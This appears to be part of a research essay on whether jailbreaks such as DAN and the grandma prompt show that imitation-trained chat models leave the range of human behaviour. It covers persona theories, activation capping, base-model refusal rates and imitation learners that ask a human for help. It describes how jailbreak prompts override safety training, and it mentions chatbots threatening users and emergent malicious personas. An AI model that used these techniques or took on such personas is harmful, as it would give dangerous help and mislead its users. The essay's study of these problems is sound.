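On the possibility reading, the model stays within the human range, because two people did what it did. On the frequency reading, it is far outside that range, because it complied 95 times and the people complied twice, a ratio of about 47 to 1. On the norm reading, each of those compliances counts as a failure, for the people as well as the model.

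The divergence from section 1 shows how bad a copy this would be. There it was about 0.01, for a receptionist who never gave out room numbers and a system that did so on one call in a hundred. Here it is

$$0.02\,\ln\frac{0.02}{0.95}+0.98\,\ln\frac{0.98}{0.05}\approx 2.8$$

Training on records of these 100 people would strongly penalize such a large gap. If a pure imitator still showed it, the most likely explanation is that its training data contained very little like the DAN prompt.

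The result depends on the invented human figure as much as on the model's. If 60 of the 100 people had helped, the factor would be about 1.6. The result also varies with the model tested. Role-play framing succeeded in only 3.5% of the attempts Gasmi and colleagues made in 2025, less than twice the invented human rate.

Each reading takes different evidence to refute. Refuting the frequency reading requires measuring how often humans and models comply in the same situation and finding a clear gap. A single case in which a decent person would plainly refuse and the model does not is enough to refute the norm reading as a universal claim, so flagrant requests of the kind the post considers already do so. The possibility reading is much harder to refute, because that takes an act no human would perform. Handing over a forbidden recipe is a poor candidate, since people wrote the recipes down.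 A survey can't establish that no human would perform an act, because even if none of 300 people complied, the true rate could still be about 1%.

A model playing DAN gives out information or abuse that a person could have written, so role-play prompts don't test the capability reading. Hubinger and colleagues see no reason to expect a purely imitative model to exceed the ability of the people it copies. Bengio and colleagues disagree, for the reasons given in section 1.

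### Fooled or badly trained?

A commenter on the post objects that someone with good values can still do terrible things after being deceived. In the novel *Ender's Game*, a boy destroys an alien planet because he believes he is playing a simulation. Another commenter applies this to the grandma prompt. If the story were true, the user would already know the recipe, and repeating it would do little harm and might comfort someone in mourning. On this account, the assistant is a "sucker" with good values that made a decent decision based on false information.

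The post's defenders reply that most jailbreaks don't depend on a false belief. This seems right for DAN, which gives no good reason for answering and, in Chua and colleagues' tests, left the harmfulness signal in place. It is less clear for the grandma prompt, though Millière points out that models can identify the story as odd when asked directly, which suggests that they know enough to see through it. Millière also describes a student who wants a practice opponent for a debate on a hateful proposition. Even if the student is sincere, helping would still conflict with avoiding harm.

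A model can also be misled without anyone deceiving it. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, gave reasoning models further training on harmless mathematics or programming problems. The models then sometimes complied with harmful requests after assuming, in their reasoning, that the user had an innocent purpose.

The objection matters less for the imitation bound than for alignment. The frequency reading compares the model with people who heard the same story, some of whom will also be fooled. If the story deceives 2 people in 100 but deceives the model 95 times in 100, the model has left the human range, whether or not its values are good. The frequency reading could therefore drop the premise that the model knows the story is false.

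That premise still affects what we should expect from better models. A gullible model imitates less gullible people poorly, and more capable imitators should do better, as Cohen and Hutter's argument assumes. The commenter who called the assistant a sucker expects that a superintelligence wouldn't fall for such stories. If models comply while registering the harm, it is less obvious that greater capability will help.

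### Designs that rely on imitation

If this view is right, a developer cannot make an imitator safe just by screening out gibberish. The screen would still help against strings found by a search algorithm, but it would not keep the system's behaviour close to the demonstrators'.

Arguments from rarity would also become weaker, because a prompt could make the copy often do something that very few of the demonstrators would ever do. The factor of 47 depends on how rare the act is among people. If one person in ten thousand would do something and a prompt makes the copy do it 95 times in 100, the factor is 9,500. It is unclear how much prompts can raise the probability of a rare behaviour. A commenter on the post first cited a theorem as showing that some prompt can bring any possible behaviour close to certainty, then reread the paper and withdrew the claim, but added that in practice the probability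 can usually be raised fairly high.

DAN is some evidence against the loose hope that an imitator of decent people will keep acting decently whatever users type. It does not refute Cohen and Hutter, whose argument also relies on the fact that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. They discuss a case similar to role play, in which an imitator continues a story about a superintelligence that takes over the world. They answer that the imitator would be copying a human author, who doesn't know how to take over the real world and so could not write a plan that works. DAN is no evidence against that answer.

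A designer could collect demonstrations of people facing con artists, sob stories and invitations to play a villain, so that such prompts are no longer unfamiliar. This would help with the stories the designer had thought of. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* deals with unfamiliar situations more directly, by having the imitator hand over to a human when it is unsure. Its main theorem is close to a formal version of the frequency reading. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, the theorem limits how likely it can be with the imitator acting instead. The requests for human help also quickly become rare. The chatbots that answered as DAN had no way to hand over to a human, so their failures aren't evidence against this method.

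## The case that the model is imitating fiction faithfully

Section 3 compared a chat model with a person working as an assistant. But people also write novels, film scripts and role-play threads, with characters who say things the writers never would. The training text is full of such writing. On this view, someone who types the DAN prompt has written the opening of a role-play thread, and the model successfully imitates fiction by continuing the thread much as a human author would.

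### From simulators to role play

The idea is slightly older than DAN. In 2022 a writer using the name janus proposed calling a text-predicting model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra, to keep people from confusing the two. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds used this distinction in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) to explain how chatbots behave.

Shanahan and colleagues start with the simplest kind of chatbot, a base model with an opening text that describes an assistant. The user's messages become part of the same text, and because the description is short, a user can add to the character or overwrite it. The training text contains many other characters, and the paper points to familiar roles that a chatbot can fall into, such as the rejected lover and the science-fiction AI that attacks people to protect itself. In February 2023, users reported that Microsoft's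 Bing chatbot had declared its love for them or threatened them with blackmail.

They add that a model never commits to one role in advance, as an actor with a script would. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a player who gives up can ask the chatbot what object it was thinking of, and it names one that fits all its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits equally well. The model never chose an object, and its answers only narrowed the range of candidates, just as its replies in a conversation narrow the range of characters it could be playing.

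Shanahan and colleagues apply the role-play account to jailbreaks. They argue that users who get a chatbot to make threats have in one sense exposed its real nature, since a model trained on every kind of human writing can produce nasty characters. But these users have not found a hidden being with plans of its own, because "it is role-play all the way down". The paper concentrates on base models, however, and DAN was used on ChatGPT, which had gone through post-training. Extending the account to DAN therefore also requires a view of what post-training does.

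### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues propose the persona selection model, which treats post-training as evidence about one of the language model's many personas, the Assistant. When developers reinforce a reply, versions of the Assistant that would have given that reply become more likely, and other versions become less likely. Several versions remain possible after post-training, and the prompt can change their likelihoods again. To predict what a chatbot will do, they recommend asking what the Assistant would do.

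Some experimental results support this case. When researchers trained models to put security flaws into code, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for flawed code. If training teaches a model what sort of character is speaking, that would explain the difference, because sabotage that nobody requested suggests malice, while sabotage on request suggests only obedience. Similarly, praising a child for bullying may be more likely to produce a bully than praising the child for playing one in a school play. In another example, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

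Marks and colleagues do not claim that a model always stays in character or that it plays the Assistant well. They are also unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the characters explain. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and might one day take it off. Intermediate possibilities include a simple mechanism that learns to choose whichever character best serves some goal. They think much heavier post-training could make their account less useful, although they noticed no decline during 2025.

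Two of their observations count against the simplest version of the account, in which a chat model merely continues documents. In one test, the user's message said that a coin toss would decide between a harmless puzzle and a program for poisoning a city's water supply, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to finish the user's sentence announcing the result. It wrote the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time, whereas its base model was typically close to even. In the other test, the same model received the first lines of instructions for making anthrax, with no conversation around them. It always changed the subject, whereas a model that merely continued documents would have continued the instructions.

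Marks and colleagues consider "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits spread to text in other voices, as one possible explanation. Persona leakage makes DAN harder to explain, since the Assistant's aversion to harm should have spread to DAN's lines too. Perhaps the leakage was weaker in 2023 models, which would fit the later fall in jailbreak success rates.

### Odds on who is speaking

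A small calculation shows how a prompt could have such a large effect without making any character less careful. Suppose that, before reading the user's message, a model gives odds of 1 to 99 that the next speaker is a character without rules and not the usual assistant. The user then pastes in the DAN prompt. Text like this is much more common in role-play threads about such characters than in ordinary requests for help, so suppose it is 500 times likelier there. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio:

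$$\frac{1}{99}\times 500=\frac{500}{99},\qquad P(\text{rule-free character})=\frac{500}{500+99}\approx 0.83$$

If the rule-free character answers 90% of forbidden questions and the assistant answers 1%, the model as a whole answers

$$0.83\times 0.9+0.17\times 0.01\approx 0.75$$

or about 75% of them. Without the prompt it would have answered about 2%.

The numbers are invented, and a real model will not contain two such tidy hypotheses, but the example still makes predictions. In it, the assistant is about ten times as likely as the rule-free character to refuse early in the conversation. An early refusal would therefore cut the probability of the rule-free character from 0.83 to 0.34, and the model would answer the next question only about 31% of the time. This agrees with Willison's impression in December 2022 that an opening refusal made the game harder. Further post-training would lower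 the starting odds of the rule-free character. If they fell to 1 to 9,999, the same prompt would raise its probability to only about 0.05, and the model would answer about 5% of the time.

On the frequency reading, whether the model stays within human behaviour depends on which humans we compare it with. Suppose 83% of documents that open this way are role-play threads, and the character answers in 90% of those. A model that answers 75% of the time is then copying human writers almost perfectly. But the same model is far outside the human range when compared with the imaginary human assistants in section 3, of whom 2 in 100 helped.

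### Replacing the assistant or deceiving it

A commenter on *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* points out that DAN and the grandma prompt probably work differently. DAN replaces the assistant with another character without changing the assistant's values, while the grandma prompt keeps the assistant but tells it a false, sympathetic story.

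In the example above, the grandma story need not change the odds on which character is speaking. If it raised the assistant's own answer rate from 1% to 50%, the model would answer about half the time even with the odds still at 1 to 99. It would still answer half the time if the assistant were the only character it ever played, so developers would have to make the assistant harder to fool. That would help little against DAN, because a different character is answering.

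Actual prompts mix these methods. The grandma prompt tells a story, but it also changes the character by asking the model to speak as the grandmother. DAN 5.0 changed the character and then threatened it with death.

The post's author accepted the distinction but replied that the safety of the whole system is what matters. Developers have to train a good character and also make sure that this character is the one answering, and the author thought jailbreaks were strong evidence that they had not managed the second task. The commenter agreed.

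The fiction account fits DAN better than the grandma story. If the assistant is still the one speaking in the grandma story, and it believes something hardly any person would, the model is not portraying a sensible human assistant very faithfully.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for changes of character inside three open chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, including consultants, bards and ghosts, and collected 1,200 answers per role to a fixed set of questions. They discarded answers in which the model had not taken on the role, then averaged the model's internal activations over the remaining answers for each role. They then looked for the direction along which these averages differed most.

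In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters at one end to roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. The default assistant was very close to the consultant end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average for the default assistant minus the average for all the fully played roles. In the middle layers, this gave nearly the same direction as the first method.

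If developers made the assistant out of characters that the model already had, something like this axis should exist before post-training, and it apparently does. When Lu and colleagues ran the chat model's answers through the base version of Gemma, they found directions nearly identical to the chat model's. When they shifted the activations of two base models toward the assistant end of the axis, the models completed sentences such as "My job is to" with more descriptions of therapists and consultants, and fewer of people with a religious purpose.

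The jailbreak tests used 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and an instruction to play someone likely to answer it. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given only the question. Pushing the models toward the assistant end made harmful answers significantly less common. They usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, Llama, playing a violent environmental extremist, suggested a boycott. Pushing the models the other way made harmful answers slightly more common.

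Lu and colleagues then tried a method that acts only when the model strays too far from the assistant, which they call activation capping:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

Here h is the model's list of internal numbers at one layer, v is the axis, ⟨h,v⟩ measures how assistant-like the model is, and τ is the lowest value they allow. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the measurement is 2, the formula adds 3v to h, which raises the measurement to 5, and if it is 7, nothing changes. They applied this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

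This is probably the best experimental support for the view, because holding the model closer to one character undid much of the jailbreaks' effect. Still, a 60% cut from the original rates would leave about 26% to 35% of answers harmful, many times the rate for plain questions. Lu and colleagues say that a single direction is unlikely to capture everything about the assistant. They also did not test any frontier models or any models with reasoning switched on.

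The character the model plays also matters, not only how far the role takes it from the assistant. In another test, Lu and colleagues assigned a role in the first message and asked a harmful question in the second. The model tended to answer more often the further the role had taken it from the assistant, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, though both were about equally far from the assistant, which is what we would expect if the model was playing its part well.

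The change can also wear off. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker who dealt in insider information and gave unethical advice. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, it moved back toward the assistant end without being told to drop the role. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

Models also drifted away from the assistant character in long conversations about emotional problems or AI consciousness, where nobody had asked for role play. This result is more worrying for the proposal to allow only humanlike input, because if sincere messages can change the character, a filter against role-play requests would not be enough. However, frontier models played the users in these tests, so real conversations may go differently.

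### Registering harm while in character

The argument in section 3 relied on evidence that a model still represents a request as harmful while it complies. The view that the model is imitating fiction predicts this too. A crime writer knows that poisoning people is wrong while writing the poisoner's lines, so a good imitation of the writer should also represent poisoning as wrong.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) examines where in the process the refusal disappears. The researchers matched harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and put both into four role-play scenarios. The four open models they tested refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests when asked plainly, but only between 0% and 10.4% in role-play. Part of this drop could have another cause, because for three of the models only the plain requests came with a standard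 instruction to be a helpful assistant.

They then measured how strongly the models' internal numbers separated harmful requests from harmless ones. A score of 1 means the separation was as strong as without role play, and 0 means there was none. When role play had removed a refusal, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 over the words of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the point where the answer begins. When the model still refused, the score at that point was 0.26 to 0.30. Reversing some of the internal changes there restored refusals, though related edits also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

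A change of speaker could produce this pattern. The request still looks harmful, but the character about to reply does not mind. However, the scenarios in this study were professional, such as academic threat analysis, and Lu and colleagues found analysts and researchers near the assistant's end of their axis. Chowdhury and colleagues also found that the persona description mattered less, on average, than the rest of the prompt. A model may therefore stop refusing without moving far from the assistant. Confirming this would require measuring both refusal and distance from the assistant in the same models.

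Harmfulness and refusal can also separate inside a model without role play. Zhao and colleagues studied plain harmful requests that models had accepted. The models' internal activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but just before the answer they resembled those for requests the models accept. This separation alone therefore does not show that another character has taken over.

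*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a chat model to have a second, honest persona that reviews what the main persona writes. In 30 attempts to jailbreak only the main persona, with DAN among the techniques, the honest persona never approved a harmful answer. When an automated tool attacked the honest persona as well, the attack succeeded after an average of four attempts. One network can evidently write harmful text as one persona and flag it as another. But the second persona came from special training, so the experiment does not show that ordinary chat models already contain one.

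### The villain's recipe

A novelist can write a convincing poisoner without including a working recipe. Readers don't need one, and the novelist may not know one or may not want to publish it. If a model were imitating fiction faithfully, its villains should be eager to help but unreliable on the details.

Much of DAN's early output was invented in this way. But some later answers, such as those from Gemini 1.5 Pro, received moderate scores on StrongREJECT, although a grader can mistake a convincing invention for a fact. When a model gives a correct recipe in DAN's voice, it combines the attitude of a fictional villain with the accuracy of a manual, which few human documents do.

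A defender could reply that the character is meant to be able to do anything, so a correct answer is in character. Role-play threads also have no editor to remove the details. But most people who write such threads would have to look the answer up, and some would not. The model would be writing what fits the story with more knowledge than the people who usually write such stories, so it may not write what a human would have written next. How often human writers would supply a real answer is an empirical question (section 6).

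Fiction also differs from a chatbot's reply in its consequences. A user who asks DAN for a fraudulent email gets one they can send, whereas a villain in a novel cannot defraud the reader. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot once the role play affects the world through the user or tools such as email.

People write about murderous machines and conquering aliens, so their writing covers a much wider range of behaviour than their own actions do. Even perfect imitation of fiction would therefore be a weaker safeguard than the imitation bound seems to provide.

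### What would count against the view

This account may fit every possible output, and if so, it predicts none of them. An answer from DAN can be explained as the model staying in character, a refusal as the assistant returning, and nonsense as the model simulating badly.

Marks and colleagues doubt that the gibberish strings found by optimisers work by making compliance a more plausible response from the Assistant. They suggest that the strings exploit a bug in the model and spoil its portrayal of the Assistant, as if someone had got the author of a story drunk. That may be correct, but the account becomes very hard to refute if its defenders can call any awkward case a bug. Marks and colleagues do accept that behaviour extremely unlike that of any real person, fictional character or other persona would be evidence against their account, though they say it is often difficult to judge whether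 a given behaviour qualifies.

The account is more useful where it makes predictions that could fail, as it did about the existence of the axis in a base model and the difference between the angel and the demon. The JailbreakHub character that declined to write campaign emails also fits the account. The account less easily explains why paraphrasing a carefully tuned jailbreak often weakens it, since the paraphrase describes the same character.

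*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) notes that in early studies, prompting a model to play a nasty character made its output much more toxic, while prompting it to play a good one gave only limited protection. This is also awkward for the view that the model simply plays whatever character the prompt describes, since one might then expect a good character to reduce toxicity about as much as a nasty one raises it. But perhaps the default assistant already behaves so well that playing a good character makes little difference.

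If post-training selects from characters the model has already learned, adding a better character to the training text should produce a more robust assistant. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* by inserting short first-person comments from a principled assistant into about 10% of the training documents. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 500 billion tokens.

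The results largely support this. On average over eight jailbreak tests, one of which used DAN-style role play, jailbreaks succeeded less often against every version trained with the comments than against a standard model. These versions also did better than a model trained without the harmful documents, so adding a good character helped more than removing bad material. The benefits shrank when the answers used in post-training did not match the character in the comments.

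The jailbreak results fit this case less well. The comments improved the models' choices in moral dilemmas only when they appeared from the start of pre-training, but adding them only near the end made the models at least as resistant to jailbreaks as adding them from the start. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent exposure to the comments strengthens the refusals that models learn in post-training. If so, resistance to DAN may depend less on the characters a model absorbed from human writing than on how well its developers trained it to refuse.

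## The case that chat models are the wrong test of the bound

On the sceptical view, role-play prompts such as DAN undo some of the training that developers add on top of imitation, so their success is not evidence about how well the underlying model imitates people. If resistance to DAN depends mostly on how well developers trained a model to refuse, a successful jailbreak may show only that this training was weak.

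Suppose the developer's system in the hotel example from section 1 gives out room numbers on one call in fifty, as the receptionists did, and extra training cuts the rate to zero. If a caller's story brings the rate back to one in fifty, the story has defeated the extra training, but the system again gives out numbers only as often as the receptionists did. If the story raises the rate to forty in fifty, the sceptic has more to explain, because the system now gives out numbers far more often than the people it copied. It therefore matters how a model behaves without safety training.

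### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for the failures of safety training. One is competing objectives, the clash between trained aims that section 3 described. They add text prediction to the aims of following instructions and avoiding harm. A prompt can be written so that a refusal would be an unlikely continuation of the text or would disobey an instruction. DAN is one of their examples, and its many rules about how to play the character draw on the training to follow instructions. It also asks for answers that begin with the character's name, which draws on text prediction, presumably because a refusal rarely follows such a label in human writing.

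Wei and colleagues checked this explanation by altering simpler prompts. One prompt got harmful answers from GPT-4 by telling it to begin with an enthusiastic phrase. The prompt stopped working when they replaced that phrase with an ordinary greeting. Another prompt banned the words models usually use to refuse, and it drew no forbidden answers when they reversed its rules.

Their other explanation, mismatched generalization, is that pre-training covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had learned to read an encoding that looks like random letters and digits, and they answered some requests in it that they refused in English. DAN fits this explanation less well because it is in plain English, although the safety training of 2022 may have included few imaginary AIs without rules. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports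 support for mismatched generalization from attacks that combine several techniques.

Attacks built on the two explanations got on-topic answers to all 32 requests that Wei and colleagues took from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. The researchers did not grade the answers for quality, so some may have been useless.

This account partly supports the sceptical view, since the prompts work by making the model's other aims override the aim of avoiding harm. But one of those other aims is text prediction. Wei and colleagues argue that once a model has begun to answer, its pre-training strongly favours continuing over suddenly reversing. What the model learned by imitating human writing therefore helps the jailbreak succeed, and a defender of the bound cannot dismiss it as irrelevant.

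### Dolly and Vicuna

The JailbreakHub survey included Dolly, a model with almost no safety training to defeat. Databricks made it by tuning Pythia 6.9B, a base model, on about 15,000 instructions and responses from its own employees, according to the company's *dolly-v2-7b Model Card*. The tuning used no reinforcement learning. According to Databricks' description of the data, quoted in Search Engine Journal, contributors were not to use generative AI or any web source except Wikipedia. If the employees obeyed, people wrote nearly all of the data. Pythia had learned from the Pile, a large text collection that includes offensive material, according to the model card *pythia 6.9b*. Dolly is therefore the closest thing to a pure imitator of humans in the survey.

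Shen and colleagues found that Dolly answered 85.7% of the forbidden questions with no jailbreak and 87.0% with an average one. This may be because many of the questions were fairly harmless, since three of the 13 topics were legal, financial and health advice. The table separates these three from six plainly harmful topics: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and violations of privacy. The figures are averages of the published rates for each topic, in per cent.

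| Model | Harmful topics, no jailbreak | Harmful topics, average jailbreak | Advice, no jailbreak | Advice, average jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9 | 60 | 73 | 71 |
| Vicuna | 27 | 58 | 58 | 68 |
| Dolly | 86 | 86 | 79 | 83 |

Requests for advice do not explain Dolly's overall rate, because it answered harmful questions slightly more often than it gave advice.

Jailbreaks made no difference to Dolly on harmful topics, which is the important result for the sceptic. Dolly had not been trained to refuse, so the prompts had no such training to undo. An average jailbreak also left GPT-3.5 well below Dolly's level, so the prompt's effect could be explained by weakened safety training alone. This comparison is rough because the two models differ in size and many other ways.

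Vicuna's developers used no reinforcement learning either, but they tuned the model on text from a chatbot trained that way. Vicuna picked up some of that chatbot's refusals, and the jailbreaks then removed many of them. So a jailbreak can work on a model that learned to refuse purely by imitation. But the same prompts often worked on the original chatbot, and Vicuna may have copied that behaviour too.

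Dolly's result also counts against the bound. The employees wrote responses to ordinary tasks, and Databricks says that, to its knowledge, the data contains no obscenity. Presumably few of them ever had to respond to a request for help with fraud, and most would surely have refused. Yet Dolly answered 88% of the fraud questions, which were in plain English with no fictional framing. If the employees are the demonstrators, Dolly was far outside the human range on the frequency reading before anyone tried to jailbreak it. The sceptic can reply that Dolly was a small, crude model. Another limitation is that GPT-4 wrote the questions, though they read much like a person's.

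### Refusal in base models

Dolly had still gone through some tuning. Base models have had none, and researchers long assumed that they do not refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) states this, although it also found that base models already had the internal signal that chat models use for refusing.

The assumption turned out to be too strong. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests, each formatted as a conversation with an assistant. The base models refused 48% on average, while the chat models made from them refused 90%. Both kinds refused about 3% of harmless requests. The researchers detected refusals by looking for typical opening phrases, so they may have missed some.

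Two of the three models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, came out after ChatGPT and may have learned from its refusals on the web. Commenters on the post add that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's training data and that Qwen's may have included machine-written text. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, is better evidence because nearly all of its training text is older than ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, usually in a short, blunt sentence without a chatbot's moralizing.

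One commenter reports a refusal rate of only 13% for Pythia 12B, a larger relative of the model Dolly was built on. The rate rose to 100% when the conversation began with a description of a helpful and polite AI assistant, though many of these refusals were only claims not to understand or not to be able to help. Another commenter suggests that a base model would predict fewer scruples from a henchman than from an assistant.

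Developers can also change how often attacks succeed by choosing different training text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded 44% of the time on an ordinary base model and 11% of the time on one whose pre-training included safety material. On a different test, *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that adding reflections on safety to the training text cut the success rate from 9.9% to 2.9%, and that a variant of the method cut it to 1.0%. These models resist attacks better, but they are less faithful imitations of what people happened to write.

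These results weaken the sceptical view. If LLaMA 1 learned from human writing to refuse half of all harmful requests, then not all refusals are added by developers after imitation. A prompt that gets a model to answer nearly everything would then override refusals learned through imitation as well as those from safety training. However, Kissane and colleagues used plain requests, so their results do not show how a base model would respond to DAN.

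Base models can also be erratic. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested the base version of Olmo 3 7B on 200 unsafe requests. They supplied the first word of each reply and let the model continue. The share of harmful replies was 0.2% with one opening and 42.4% with another that differed only in punctuation and spacing. Such a small change would be unlikely to affect whether a human assistant agreed to help with a crime.

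A defender could say that each opening is typical of a different kind of document, and that the model was continuing each kind correctly. Wang and colleagues do trace such cues to training data. In one experiment, they further trained two copies of a partly trained model, one on the original text and one on text with "chicken" in place of "okay". When they opened the replies with "chicken", the first copy scored 2.4% on a mathematics test and the second 37.2%. But both openings in the safety test made the model's internal state more like the same source, a set of machine-written reasoning examples, so the type of document cannot be the whole explanation. Olmo also learned partly from machine-written text, so even its base version is not purely an imitator of people.

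### Base models as mixtures of people

The best evidence that post-training turns an imitator into something else comes from research on simulating people. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe the human conversation that a base model learns to predict as a mixture of possible speakers:

$$p^*(u\mid c)=\int p^*(u\mid c,z)\,p^*(z\mid c)\,dz$$

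Here c is the conversation so far, u is what a person says next, and z stands for the speaker's beliefs, mood and aims, which the conversation only partly reveals. Predicting u means considering every possible speaker and giving more weight to those who fit the conversation. On this account, post-training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of c, so the model answers everyone in much the same voice.

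One study compared seven base models with their tuned versions on five collections of conversations. The base models predicted human replies about as well as their own. The tuned models predicted their own replies very well and human replies much less well, as one would expect if they had stopped writing the way people do.

This supports the sceptic's claim that a chat model is a poor stand-in for an imitator, though the experiments were about predicting what users say, not how an assistant answers harmful requests. The theory behind the experiments is also incomplete. Kang and colleagues argue that pre-training brings a model close to the human distribution because it minimizes the divergence from human text to the model, but Section 1 showed that this divergence can be tiny even when the model sometimes does things no human does. They themselves mention that base models occasionally produce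 replies that don't belong in the conversation.

DAN is also evidence against the idea that a tuned model has only one personality. If its personality hardly depended on the conversation, asking it to play a different character should not have worked so well.

### Why new situations are hard for an imitator

If someone built a pure imitator, DAN might still get it to misbehave, for a reason unrelated to safety training. Cohen and colleagues consider a Bayesian imitator, which weights many theories of how its demonstrator behaves by how well they fit the demonstrator's recorded behaviour, then acts on the weighted average.

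Imagine such a system at the hotel. It has two theories, which fit every recorded call equally well because no caller ever proposed a role-play game. On the strict theory, a receptionist who gets such an invitation gives out the room number 2% of the time. On the playful theory, the figure is 90%. When the first such call comes in, the system gives out the number with probability

$$0.5\times 0.02+0.5\times 0.90=0.46$$

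If the strict theory is true, this is 23 times the human rate, and the system has made no mistake in its reasoning.

Cohen and colleagues prove that rival theories of this sort always exist. A rival can be built from any program that predicts the demonstrator by adding a clause that makes it behave differently after a certain event. If the clause adds Δ bits to the program, the altered version starts with at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> of the original's weight, which is 1/1,024 for a clause of 10 bits. Both versions make the same predictions until the event happens, so no amount of data from before then can separate them.

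This alone does not explain DAN, because a probability of one in a thousand is far below the rates in the JailbreakHub survey. Something has to raise it. In their paper, a reinforcement learner does so by seeking reward, and they found signs of this when they trained one on top of Mixtral 8x7B, a real base model. With DAN, users may have raised the probability by trying many prompts and sharing the ones that worked.

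### A learner that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* avoids the problem by having the learner use the lowest probability that any serious theory gives to an action, not the average. The learner takes a theory seriously if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all likelier ones, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. Write Π<sub>α</sub> for the set of serious theories, π for one of them, h for everything that has happened so far and a for a possible action. Then

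$$q(a\mid h)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi_\alpha}\pi(a\mid h),\qquad \theta(h)=1-\sum_a q(a\mid h)$$

The learner takes action a on its own with probability q. With the remaining probability, θ, it asks the demonstrator to act and learns from what the demonstrator does.

At the hotel, the lowest probability of giving out the number is 0.02, from the strict theory, and the lowest probability of refusing is 0.10, from the playful one. These add up to 0.12, so when the DAN-like call comes in, the learner asks a human receptionist the other 88% of the time. If the receptionist refuses, the playful theory loses weight, because it gave refusal a probability of only 0.10, while the strict theory gave it 0.98. After three such refusals, the playful theory has about a thousandth of the total weight. If α is 0.01, the learner then stops considering it and gives out the number on 2% of these calls, as the receptionists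 do.

Even on the first call, the total chance that someone gives out the number is 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.02, or just under 4%, compared with 46% for the averaging system. As long as the true theory is in the set, q cannot be higher than the demonstrator's own probability, so the total, including the cases in which the demonstrator acts, is at most twice that probability. A single prompt therefore could not produce a gap like the factor of 47 in section 3.

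The learner could still drop the true theory by bad luck. The chance of this ever happening is at most α/w, where w is the true theory's starting weight. Here, that limit is 0.01/0.5 = 2%.

Over a long series of actions, small differences can add up and lead to quite different events. The main theorem covers this case. Let B be some bad event within t steps, and let p be its probability if the demonstrator had acted throughout. The probability that B happens with the learner acting, while the true theory stays in the set, is at most

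$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\frac{t^2 s}{27p}-3\log\log\left(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3},\qquad s=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where |A| is the number of possible actions. As p shrinks toward zero, so does this limit. The quantity s also limits how much the learner asks for help, because the sum of θ³ over its whole life has an expected value of at most s.

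However, the limit shrinks extremely slowly. With the hotel's numbers (two actions, α = 0.01 and w = 0.5), s is 120 million. Over 1,000 calls, the limit falls below 1 only if p is smaller than about 1 in 10<sup>21,000</sup>. So the theorem shows that such a learner can exist but does not give engineers a usable safety margin.

The learner may do much better in practice than its proof guarantees. The paper simulates a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, any of whom will leave if the recommendations start to look wrong. The learner had about half a million hypotheses about the agent's taste. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left.

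### The conditions chat models do not meet

The theorem requires that the true demonstrator be among the learner's theories, which the paper concedes is often unrealistic. A chat model has no single demonstrator, since it learned from millions of writers and then from the people and programs that rated its answers. The designer also has to set α well below w, whose value nobody knows in advance.

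The bound also requires a demonstrator to be available at all times, and ChatGPT had none. Providing one for a service with hundreds of millions of users could be expensive, particularly if each new version of DAN counts as a new situation.

The main theorem also assumes a "fair" environment, in which the world responds to an action the same way whether the demonstrator or the learner chose it. DAN violates this condition rather directly. People ask a chat model to pretend to be an AI without rules because they know they are talking to a machine, so the model faces situations that its demonstrators never did.

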